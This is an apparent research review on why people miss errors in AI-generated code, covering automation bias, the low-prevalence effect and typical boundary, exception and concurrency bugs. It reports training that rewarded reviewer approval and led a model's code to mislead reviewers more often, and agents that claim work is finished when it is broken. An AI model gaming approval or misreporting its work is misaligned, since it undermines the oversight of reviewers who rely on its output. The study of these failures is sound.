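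If the second run, which rewarded passing all the tests, used the same limits, the limits can't fully explain why the two-test reward misled reviewers so much more. They could still have made the effect larger. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the paper probably overstates the effect considerably.

The direction of the programming result seems credible, but there is little reason to expect other models or training methods to produce an 18-point rise in false acceptances. The 29.6% figure is more reliable because it was measured before the disputed training. Even before that training, ten screened reviewers who had ten minutes and could run tests accepted about three in ten wrong programs.

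### Wrong answers from early ChatGPT

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The answers mixed code with explanation and came from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. The study found incorrect information in 52% of them. Current models are far better, so the study is now useful mainly for its findings about the people who read the answers.

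Eleven students and one professional software engineer took part in that half of the study. The researchers selected eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer in the same format and rated both. They had twenty minutes in total and got through about five questions on average, or roughly two minutes per answer. They could run code, search the web and read documentation, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

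Participants failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers. They all ran code from at least one answer, so being able to test the code didn't prevent these mistakes. Kabir and colleagues observed that people often missed errors when an answer was hard to check, for example when they had to read long documentation.

The researchers interviewed the twelve participants about why they had missed errors. Seven said the answers had seemed logical and insightful, or had been thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. With only twelve participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a real one. The participants' explanations are weak evidence of why they missed errors, because people don't always know why they believed something.

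Overall, participants could tell that the human answers were better, rating them 4.4 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. They still preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and in 77% of those cases it was wrong. That share is high partly because five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong.

Kaufman and colleagues tested whether explanations help readers find errors by adding a plain-English comment to most of the assertions, describing what each one checked. Even accurate comments didn't significantly improve participants' judgments. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but the incomplete comments did make participants significantly more confident.

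## Why does fluent code get less scrutiny?

There are at least six proposed explanations for why people overlook errors in code that reads well. The one with the best support from programming is that people can approve a change without understanding it, whereas they usually have to understand it to write it by hand. Automation bias, the tendency to check an automated system's output less than the task requires, has almost as much support, and existing experiments can't cleanly separate the two. The third is that errors in generated code look less surprising than human ones. Support is weaker for the ideas that people overestimate how well they understand code and that they take ease of reading as a sign of correctness. The last explanation, that people miss errors more often when errors are rare, has strong evidence, but that evidence comes from visual tasks such as reading mammograms.

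*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to several of these explanations. In it, 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, wrote functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code contained a planted error that made the automated checks fail, and a comment beside the failed checks pointed out the error. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a subtle planted error. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them didn't guarantee a correct program.

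Participants easily identified the errors that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 subtle ones. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. The fix rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

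### The lost check on understanding

As Spinellis noted, a programmer has to understand a system to write a working change by hand, but can approve a generated change without that understanding.

A reviewer can approve a colleague's code without understanding it, but the colleague probably understood it. Generated code may enter a project without anyone having understood it. If this matters, more errors should survive when a person only approves the code than when a person writes it, especially errors in details the writer would have had to think about.

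For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers work on small tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. One task was to write the part of a web service that updates a user's profile. The model's code took the user's ID from the incoming request instead of the login session, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. One developer noticed this immediately. A person writing the code by hand could easily have made the same mistake, because the task description listed the ID as part of the request, but they would have had to write the line that decides whose profile to change.

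Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI tools move security thinking from writing to reviewing, where it competes with time pressure. They had no group working without AI, so their sessions can't show that the tools caused the change. Oh and colleagues did include such a group in their 2023 experiment. Those developers wrote less insecure code than the ones who received whole blocks of generated code, except on the database task. That exception shows that writing code yourself doesn't ensure that you understand its risks.

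People report understanding generated code less well than their own. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 participants wrote some code themselves and produced some with a language model, then rated their understanding of each. Twelve rated their understanding of their own code higher, three rated the generated code higher, and 18 rated both the same. Yet in interviews, all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Nine said that their understanding of it is usually weak and that it feels more like unfamiliar code. So 21 participants acknowledged a general gap that they hadn't reported for the code they had just produced. They may have understood that code as well as they reported, or they may have overrated their understanding, and the ratings alone can't show which.

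In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants could hand in the code as soon as it passed the checks and they were satisfied with it. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the subtle error and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. But they also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the error (62%, compared with 43% when they missed it), perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about the requirements.

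The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One described asking an agent to build something, trying a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Another said he didn't look at much of what the agent was doing unless it wasn't working.

### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began long before language models, with studies of systems that monitor equipment or advise people on decisions. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and tried to explain automation bias together with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Some people use coding agents in a similar way. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and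 colleagues gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back only to inspect the result, while another scrolled through YouTube as the agent worked.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it. (Omission here means the person's oversight, not a missing check or case in the code.) Spinellis gives accepting a duplicated routine as an example of commission in coding, and failing to notice a missing test or error handler as an example of omission. A developer who approves wrong code because it passed the automated checks may be making both errors, by accepting the agent's code and by treating the lack of warnings as proof that it works.

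Automation bias is people's tendency to accept more wrong answers when they believe a machine produced or approved them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The experiment didn't test programming, but effort probably matters at least as much in code review, where accepting a change takes one click and correcting it can take hours.

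The evidence on professionals is less clear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Experts in a few other studies showed some bias on their own kind of task, but the evidence was much weaker. A developer reviewing a change to their own project may therefore be less prone to automation bias than a laboratory participant, who won't have to maintain the code.

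The experiments by Oh and by Dissanayake don't isolate automation bias, because participants who received finished code from a machine also no longer needed to understand it. A cleaner test gives people identical code labeled as coming from different sources, and some researchers have done this while tracking readers' eyes.

In Oh and colleagues' experiment, developers who used the assistant only to complete lines accepted fewer of the planted flaws than those who received whole blocks. Both groups had an automated assistant, but those completing lines still had to put the program together themselves. This slightly favours the explanation that developers scrutinise generated code less because they lose the check on their understanding that comes from assembling a program. The comparison is only suggestive, because many in the line-completion group had bypassed the assistant at first.

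### Lost surprise

Reviewers look again at lines that look odd, which helps them find errors if odd lines are more likely to be wrong. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested whether they are, using a simple language model to measure how unusual each line of human-written code was.

Their measure is entropy, or average surprise. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the surprise of that token is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. The entropy of a line with *N* tokens is the average:

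*H* = −(1/*N*) × (log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ)

Suppose a line has four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2. Its entropy is 1 bit. If a programmer replaces the last token with one whose probability is 1/64, the entropy rises to (1 + 1 + 1 + 6)/4 = 2.25 bits. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power *H*. This is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, which is 2 for the first line and about 4.8 for the second.

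Ray and colleagues collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. They treated the lines a fix deleted as buggy and the lines it added as correct. Their model estimated probabilities by counting short sequences of tokens in the file itself and in the project's other files, so its estimates reflected patterns specific to the file as well as those common across the project.

Buggy lines were more surprising than other lines. For fixes that deleted one or two lines, they had about 1.7 bits more entropy. When the researchers included fixes that deleted up to 30 lines, the difference fell to about 0.8 bits, perhaps because large fixes also delete lines that weren't at fault. Entropy usually dropped after the fix.

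In Netty, a library for network programming, a programmer had called `setSuccess` in a file that used `trySuccess` three times elsewhere. Correcting the name reduced the line's entropy from 6.0 to 1.3 bits. In Lucene, a search library, the code created a folder without checking whether that had worked. Adding the check reduced the entropy from 9.2 to 5.3 bits. Even leaving out a check can make a line look unusual, because programmers usually include one.

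But one of the bugs looked ordinary. A developer had copied a line containing the variable `maxChunkSize` from elsewhere in the project and forgotten to change it to `maxHeaderSize`. The line wasn't surprising because the same line already appeared in the project, and correcting it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits. One might expect a language model that writes likely code to make more errors of this kind and fewer of the kind found in Netty.

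Surprise was a fairly weak guide to bugs even in human code. Ray and colleagues measured how quickly a reviewer would find bugs by reading the most surprising lines first. Over the first 5% of lines, this was 17% better than choosing lines at random. It was more than twice as good as random once they adjusted the surprise scores for the type of line and how often such lines had contained bugs before.

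Results on generated code are mixed. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) cites a study by Xu and Sheng, which found that perplexity varies less from line to line in generated code than in human code. Fewer lines should then stand out, but the study doesn't show whether the wrong lines are the ones that blend in. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that whether generated code is more predictable overall depends on which model wrote it. Simple statistical models trained on generated code were also poor at predicting human code, so the two differ in style. A line that a language model rates as likely may still look odd to a person who knows the project's habits, as `setSuccess` might have in Netty.

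Surprise may still give some indication of errors in generated code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which generated programs with higher entropy were less likely to be correct. The 2025 uncertainty study found no such link. Different models, tasks or ways of measuring uncertainty could explain the disagreement.

A person reading the code can't see these probabilities, which are only a rough guide to what would surprise them. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) concludes that perplexity is a noisy signal of how well people understand code. A few improbable tokens may not bother a reader at all, and predictable code can still be hard to reason about because of subtle dependencies between its parts.

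*The Fools are Certain* suggests that a development team could review code more lightly when the model is highly confident in it. This would save time if the model's confidence tracks correctness. But errors like the `maxChunkSize` one would get the lightest review.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation before rating their understanding again.

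People gave lower ratings after trying to explain the items. The overestimation was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does or how to operate it with knowing how its parts produce the result. The same confusion could happen with code. A reader who knows that the online shop's page-count function divides the number of items by the page size may feel that they understand the function. They won't discover that item 101 has no page until they try to explain what happens to it.

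If this illusion lets errors through, reviewers should be confident before they explain the code and less confident afterwards, and some should find the error while explaining. Experiments on generated code have established the initial confidence fairly well. Besides Dissanayake and colleagues' result, Kaufman and Murali found that programmers were about equally confident in their judgments of correct and incorrect assertions. But overconfidence has other possible causes, including too much trust in a passed test. To show that the illusion is responsible, a study would have to ask reviewers to rate their understanding, explain the code step by step and rate their understanding again.

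Spinellis also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill tend to overestimate it, and infers that junior programmers are more at risk of accepting faulty generated code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the subtle errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, however. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience improved accuracy. Beginners may also miss more errors because they know less, even if they are no more overconfident than other programmers.

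### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read or understand. In theory, people mistake this ease for a sign of truth or quality. *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong, 2022) tested a version of this idea on charts. The first experiment tested whether camouflaging charts made them harder to read. In the second, people invested money in two imaginary companies and said how much they trusted each one. The results supported a link between how easily people could read a chart and how much they trusted it.

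The effect doesn't always appear. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) describes the psychologist Oppenheimer's view that people interpret the feeling of ease according to what they think caused it, and don't rely on it if they can see another plausible cause. A programmer who knows that language models write tidy code whether or not it is correct might therefore discount the tidiness.

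The theory predicts that people will accept a program with a given error more often if it has clearer names and a neater layout. Testing this requires versions of a program that differ only in how easy they are to read, and such tests of code are hard to find. The supporting evidence from programming is mostly self-reported. In Kabir and colleagues' study, for example, some participants blamed missed errors on how logical or readable the answers had seemed.

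Readable code also makes errors easier to find, which counteracts any drop in scrutiny. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained for approval, but that training had also made its code harder to read. So even if tidy code makes people less suspicious, it may help them find more errors overall, and making code less readable would be a poor way to get people to check it.

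### Rarity

As models improve, a smaller share of their code will be wrong. Research on visual search suggests that people will then miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people searching pictures for a target miss it much more often when it seldom appears. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

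Specialists also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

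Researchers are still discussing why people miss rare targets. People may answer too quickly because the answer is nearly always "no". In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to attention drifting from the task.

Even if the effect carries over to code, fewer errors should still get through with better models. In the earlier example, a reviewer sees 100 changes and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so 8 get through when 20 are wrong. If a better model makes only 10 wrong changes, but the reviewer becomes less alert and accepts 60% of them, 6 get through. That is still fewer than 8, but more than the 4 that an equally alert reviewer would have accepted. Each remaining error is more likely to reach users, so the benefit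 of the better model is smaller than it looks.

Code review also differs from searching a picture because a wrong line often looks the same as a right one, and because a reviewer can run the program.

Four of the six programs each participant received in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were wrong at first, yet participants still missed 61% of the subtle errors, so rarity can't explain most of the misses. Alertness may fade after a visible failure, though. Participants fixed the subtle error 12 times out of 24 when the task came immediately after one that had failed its checks, but only once out of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but only six people contributed to the second figure. Across all tasks, participants fixed about 40% of the subtle errors whether or not they had already seen a visible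 failure.

Participants also saw the results for their first three programs before they started the next three. The share of subtle errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Learning that errors were common may have made them more careful, but they had also had more practice.

### Developers who distrust the code and accept it anyway

Several of these explanations suggest that people trust generated code too much, yet many developers say they don't trust it. BetaNews' *Developers don't trust AI-generated code* reports a Sonar survey in which 96% of developers did not trust that generated code was functionally correct. Among less experienced developers, 66% said that it often looks correct but isn't reliable, and 40% said that it takes more effort to review than human code. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits commercially from such results. In the 2025 Stack Overflow poll,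 fewer than half of developers distrusted AI output, but some of the others may not have trusted it either.

This knowledge often fails to change what they do. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security before giving 14 of them a programming task. In the interviews, most rated their trust in AI tools between 4 and 7 out of 10, and some compared the model to a junior colleague whose work they had to check. Minutes later, few or none of them mentioned security in their first prompt. (The paper says in one place that none of the 14 did and in another that 12 left it out.)

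Only two developers caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that anyone could edit another user's profile, and the other asked the model whether any security concerns remained and learned from its answer about a type of attack he hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. This was a small study with nothing at stake, and one participant said he wouldn't have accepted the same result at work. But the interviews had just reminded everyone of security, which may have made them more careful than usual.

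General distrust of generated code may do little because it applies equally to every line and so doesn't help developers decide where to look. It also doesn't make checking quicker. Developers can believe that models often make mistakes and still feel sure about the program in front of them, especially after it has passed a few tests.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people's sense of how carefully they had checked was a better guide to whether they had fixed an error than their confidence was. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two subtle errors and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, on a 5-point scale, for the task where they had fixed the error. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a manager couldn't use them to identify the most careful reviewers. People who frequently gave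 AI agents long tasks were no better at finding the errors than people who seldom did.

Checking didn't always help either. Some participants ran general tests that couldn't have exposed the error, and others misinterpreted evidence of it.

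## Which logic errors, boundary errors and missing checks escape review?

Reviewers seem most likely to miss an error when no line looks wrong, either because a check is missing or because the code fails only on unusual inputs. In a 2021 experiment, 35% of reviewers missed a security hole visible in the code as a well-known pattern, while 79% missed one caused by an unchecked number. However, the researchers wrote that code themselves, and comparable figures for each kind of error in generated code are hard to find.

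Several catalogues of faults in model-generated code help a reviewer know what to look for, but researchers usually found these faults with tests or automatic checkers, not by watching people review code.

### What the catalogues count

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* sorts faults into ten patterns. It draws on a sample of 333 attempts by three early models (CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex) to write Python functions from real projects, given short descriptions. All 333 had failed a benchmark's unit tests. Two researchers labelled each attempt independently and agreed on about 78% before discussing the rest. Syntax errors stop a program from running, but some other patterns can go unnoticed, including missing corner cases, misinterpretations of the request, and "prompt-biased code", which relies too heavily on the examples or wording in the request.

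This method leaves out many of the errors that matter most to a reviewer. If the tests didn't cover an error, the program passed, and the error couldn't be in the sample.

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, also started from failed tests, but they used seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Functional bugs, in which the code runs but does the wrong thing, were the most common type, and syntax bugs were the least common. On 140 tasks taken from GitHub projects, the commercial models did better than the open ones, particularly at avoiding syntax errors and crashes. This suggests that syntax errors and crashes disappear faster than functional bugs as models improve, though all seven models are now well out of date.

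Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies published between January 2020 and June 2026, and functional bugs were again among the most frequently reported categories. How often a category was reported partly reflects what researchers were looking for.

Other catalogues rely on static analysis, in which a tool checks code for known bad patterns without running it. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) groups the rules of one such tool, Sonar, into categories such as control-flow mistakes, mishandled exceptions, leaked resources and concurrency. A rule can detect a condition that is always true, but not an online shop's failure to round its page count up, because the correct rounding depends on the shop's requirements.

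*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) comes closer to showing what escapes review. It classifies the problems that static analysis found in the final version of C++ code that developers submitted, so these problems had survived any checks before submission. But the classification doesn't include review comments, so it can't show whether anyone read the faulty lines.

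Researchers can also take known bugs from real projects and try to identify which ones a model wrote. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran a detector for generated code on two collections of known bugs. It classified 10.8% of the bugs in one collection and 5.6% in the other as probably model-written. The researchers had no record of who wrote the code, so they couldn't check these results. The detector also flagged a shrinking share of the code in active projects between 2021 and 2025, when developers were rapidly adopting AI tools, so it was probably missing a growing share of generated code.

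Even when we know a model wrote a bug, finding it later doesn't prove that a reviewer missed it. Perhaps nobody reviewed the change, as Duma and colleagues found for most AI-generated changes on GitHub. A reviewer may have noticed the problem and accepted it anyway, or the line may have been correct until somebody changed another part of the program. To show that an error escaped review, a researcher needs evidence that someone read the faulty code and approved it. Experiments and a few accounts of real incidents provide this evidence.

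### Boundaries and unusual inputs

The page count that loses the last item is a boundary error, meaning that the code goes wrong at the edge of a range. Here is another, in a function that should return the last `n` entries in a list of daily sales:

```python
def last_days(sales, n):
    return sales[-n:]
```

A Python function that returns the last `n` days of sales with `sales[-n:]` works when `n` is 3, 7 or 30. When `n` is 0, it returns the entire sales history, because minus zero is zero and `sales[0:]` means "from the first entry to the end". The line is short and idiomatic, so a quick read is unlikely to reveal the problem, and a simple test with 3 days will pass. A boundary test, which tries the smallest and largest values the function should accept, exposes it.

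Sometimes the boundary test isn't enough by itself. Suppose a shop offers 10% off orders of $100 or more, and the code contains this condition:

```python
if total > 100:
    discount = 0.10
```

The code wrongly gives no discount on an order of exactly $100. A tester who tries that amount won't recognize the error without checking the shop's rule, because discounting only orders over $100 would be an equally reasonable policy.

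Starting values can also cause errors on inputs that the programmer didn't consider:

```python
def highest(temperatures):
    best = 0
    for t in temperatures:
        if t > best:
            best = t
    return best
```

This code works when at least one temperature is zero or above, but in a week when every temperature is below zero, it reports a high of 0. The mistake is so common that an experienced programmer may recognise it at a glance, and a test with only negative numbers will reveal it to anyone else. An empty list also produces 0, which looks like a real temperature.

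Extreme sizes are harder to test. In Java, `int middle = (low + high) / 2` finds the midpoint between two positions in a list. If the sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value an `int` can hold, it wraps around to a negative number. This can only happen in a list with more than a billion entries, so few people would test for it. They would find the error only if they knew about the limit or encountered the failure in production.

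In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, only 10% of participants caught one wrong assertion and only 18% caught another. Both assertions failed on repeated values, so someone who had tried a list such as 4, 4 would have had a good chance of noticing either error. These results suggest that people often don't think of the input that would expose an error, but so few people judged each assertion that the shared failure on repeated values could be a coincidence.

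Reviewers of human-written code find some of these errors. In the experiment mentioned above, described in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to a Java program online. The researchers had planted a security flaw and a corner-case bug, an error that appears only in an unusual situation. Only 76 of the 146 (52%) found the corner-case bug on the first reading, although the researchers had chosen this kind of bug because reviewers typically check for it.

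After the first reading, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a security flaw and gave those who had missed it a chance to look again. Nobody found the corner-case bug this time. They were looking for the security flaw, and some who might have found the bug had probably stopped reading by then.

### Conditions that fit the examples but not the rule

People often explain what they want by giving examples. A model can write code that handles every example correctly but follows a different rule. Say a developer asks for a function that finds the latest version of a program, and gives the versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9 as an example:

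```python
def latest(versions):
    return max(versions)
```

If the versions are stored as text, Python compares them one character at a time. This correctly picks 1.9 from the example, and the error stays hidden until version 1.10 comes out. The function then still returns 1.9, because the character "1" comes before "9", and the program may tell users that they already have the latest version.

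This code has no obvious boundary. A tester has to know that version numbers aren't decimals, which is part of the specification (what the program should do) even if nobody wrote it down. The SymPy patch described earlier failed similarly. It made the reported example work by skipping a check, when the rule required a better one.

Models can also add a step that nobody requested. In one example from *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, the task was to collect the options that a command-line program accepts and return them as text, separated by spaces. Codex wrote code that collected the options and then, in its last line, sorted them alphabetically:

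```python
return " ".join(sorted(flags))
```

The sorted list contains all the options and looks tidier than an unsorted one. If a tester uses options that are already in alphabetical order, the result is correct. The researchers counted the program as faulty because the request hadn't asked for sorting, and they argue that a human developer would rarely add it. But a reviewer could reasonably have accepted the program, since the request didn't specify any order. Settling the matter requires checking whether anything else in the project depends on the original order.

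Reading the code more carefully may not catch errors like these. The function that finds the latest version does exactly what it appears to do, so a reviewer who works out its behavior and then asks whether it seems sensible may well approve it. A reviewer who first writes down what the function should return for a few new inputs has a better chance of catching the error, because they aren't starting from the model's interpretation of the task.

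### Altered control flow in moved code

Control flow is the order in which a program runs its instructions, including which ones it repeats or skips. *Refactoring* is reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by moving part of a long file into a new one. Reviewers expect the moved code to be identical, so they have little reason to reread it.

In 2025, this expectation appears to have contributed to an outage at Sketch, a company that makes a coding agent. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) reports that a model changed a `break` to a `continue` while moving a block of code from one file to another. As a result, an error that the program should have logged once caused an infinite loop, which crashed the system.

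The two words look equally natural inside a loop. This simplified example shows the difference:

```python
while True:
    item, error = fetch_next()
    if error:
        log(error)
        break        # the moved version has: continue
    if item is None:
        break
    handle(item)
```

`break` leaves the loop, so the program records the error and stops, while `continue` goes back to the top and tries again. If the cause of the error is still there, the program keeps failing and logging the error forever. When no error occurs, neither instruction runs and the two versions behave identically.

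People usually move code by cutting and pasting, which makes an exact copy, but a model often writes the block out again token by token, and any token can differ from the original. The usual diff shows the old block as deleted from one file and the new block as added to another, so a reviewer would have to compare them line by line to notice that one word had changed.

Ordinary tests also miss this error unless one of them makes `fetch_next` fail. The easiest reliable check is to have a program compare the deleted block with the added one and report any difference. This works for moved code because nothing in it should change.

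Schneier calls the incident a failure of processing integrity. He thinks a patch could prevent this exact mistake, but that the larger problem is much harder to solve. One commenter was surprised that the team had relied on manual review to check the refactoring. The comment suggests that someone did review the change, but Schneier's account is short and second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how closely they read the moved block.

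### Swallowed exceptions

When a Python program can't complete an instruction, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless some other code handles it. Code that catches an exception and carries on as though nothing had happened is said to "swallow" it. For example:

```python
def load_prices(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except Exception:
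        return {}
```

If the price file is missing or damaged, this function returns an empty set of prices without reporting an error, and the shop may appear to have nothing for sale. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would have stopped with an error message.

The handler can look careful to a reviewer. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study often began by looking for lines that might crash, and this code has none. It also passes a simple test with a valid file. A test with a missing file exposes the behaviour, but reviewers need the specification to tell whether it is wrong. An empty result might be right for a missing file of optional settings, but it is probably a bad response to a missing price list.

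Swallowed exceptions are easier to find automatically than most of the errors in this section, because they leave a recognisable pattern in the code. The Sonar rules in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* cover several forms, including exceptions that the code suppresses or fails to pass on. A tool can flag every such handler, and a reviewer can then decide which are acceptable.

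### Concurrency and production load

A program is concurrent if it does several things at overlapping times, as a web service does when it serves many customers. Concurrency errors depend on timing, so each line can be correct by itself. Consider a shop that checks its stock before it ships an item:

```python
if stock[item] > 0:
    stock[item] -= 1
    ship(item)
```

Suppose one item is left and two customers order it at almost the same moment. The shop's program checks the stock for the first customer and finds one item. Before it subtracts that item, it checks the stock for the second customer and also finds one. Both orders go through, and the shop has sold an item it doesn't have.

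A person testing the program alone will probably never see this error, because it requires another order to arrive between checking the stock and reducing it. If orders for the item arrive at random, at an average of *r* per second, and the gap lasts *t* seconds, the chance of this is 1 − e^(−*rt*). With a gap of one millisecond, the chance is about 0.1% at one order per second. At 200 orders per second, as in a popular sale, it is about 18%, so code that has worked for months can fail during the sale.

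A reviewer can find the error by asking what happens if something else changes the stock between the first line and the second. A load test that sends many orders at once can also reveal it, but passing the test doesn't prove that the code is safe. Static analysis detects some well-known errors in Java, such as faulty attempts to ensure that only one part of a program sets up a shared object. It can't detect every sequence of steps that should run without interruption, because which steps belong together often depends on what the data means.

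*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company whose software was written by a coding agent on Replit, an online programming platform. The company imported the program in July 2026 as a single change of about 241,000 lines. Many of its defects appeared only under production load and with real data. Some may have come from empty fields and extreme values, which real data contains and test data often lacks, rather than from concurrency.

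The case shows how errors that earlier checks missed can surface in production, but it provides little evidence about reviewers. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 480 hours to read a change that size, so probably no one read all of it.

### Missing checks

To find an omission, a reviewer has to think of a line that should be there and notice that it isn't. Ray and colleagues found that a missing check can make the code around it look unusual, but this only happens where programmers normally include the check.

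In a survey of developers who use coding agents, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 41% said their agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often received plausible but incorrect output. Developers can only report the problems they noticed, so the survey doesn't show how many omissions they missed.

The best evidence on how often reviewers miss a missing check comes from a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues. Participants reviewed a change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. Each received one of two versions, and both had a security flaw because the program used input from users without checking it.

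In one version, the program looked up an employee by pasting the user-supplied ID directly into a database query. Instead of an ID, an attacker can enter query code, such as a condition that is always true, and the database will treat it as part of the query. This is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. It is one of the best-known security flaws, and the line that joins the query to the ID is easy to recognise.

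In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its limits, and a user could gain something by entering a negative one. This simplified Python example has a flaw of the same kind:

```python
def take_leave(employee, days):
    if days <= employee.days_left:
        employee.days_left -= days
        approve(employee, days)
```

The function rejects a request for more days of leave than the employee has left. But a request for −5 days passes the check, and subtracting −5 adds five days to the employee's allowance. Because the code already contains a sensible check, a reviewer may not think to check whether another is missing.

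Participants didn't know at first that the study was about security. After their first review, the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again:

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it on the first reading | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

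The warning helped 46% of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number. Some people in the second group thought the corner-case bug was the vulnerability, so finding one error may have stopped them from looking for the other. Others said they hadn't paid enough attention, had focused on other aspects of the code or didn't know enough about security.

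Both flaws were missing checks, so these results don't show that omissions are always hard to find. The SQL injection left a visible, well-known pattern that a reviewer could recognise from a textbook without working out what an attacker might do, but finding the unchecked number required them to imagine someone asking for a negative amount. The experiment can't separate the effect of how visible a flaw is from the effect of how well known it is. It also had no group that reread the code without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

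A boundary test with a negative number would expose the flaw, but the reviewer has to think of trying one, and a reviewer who does has nearly found the flaw already.

### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

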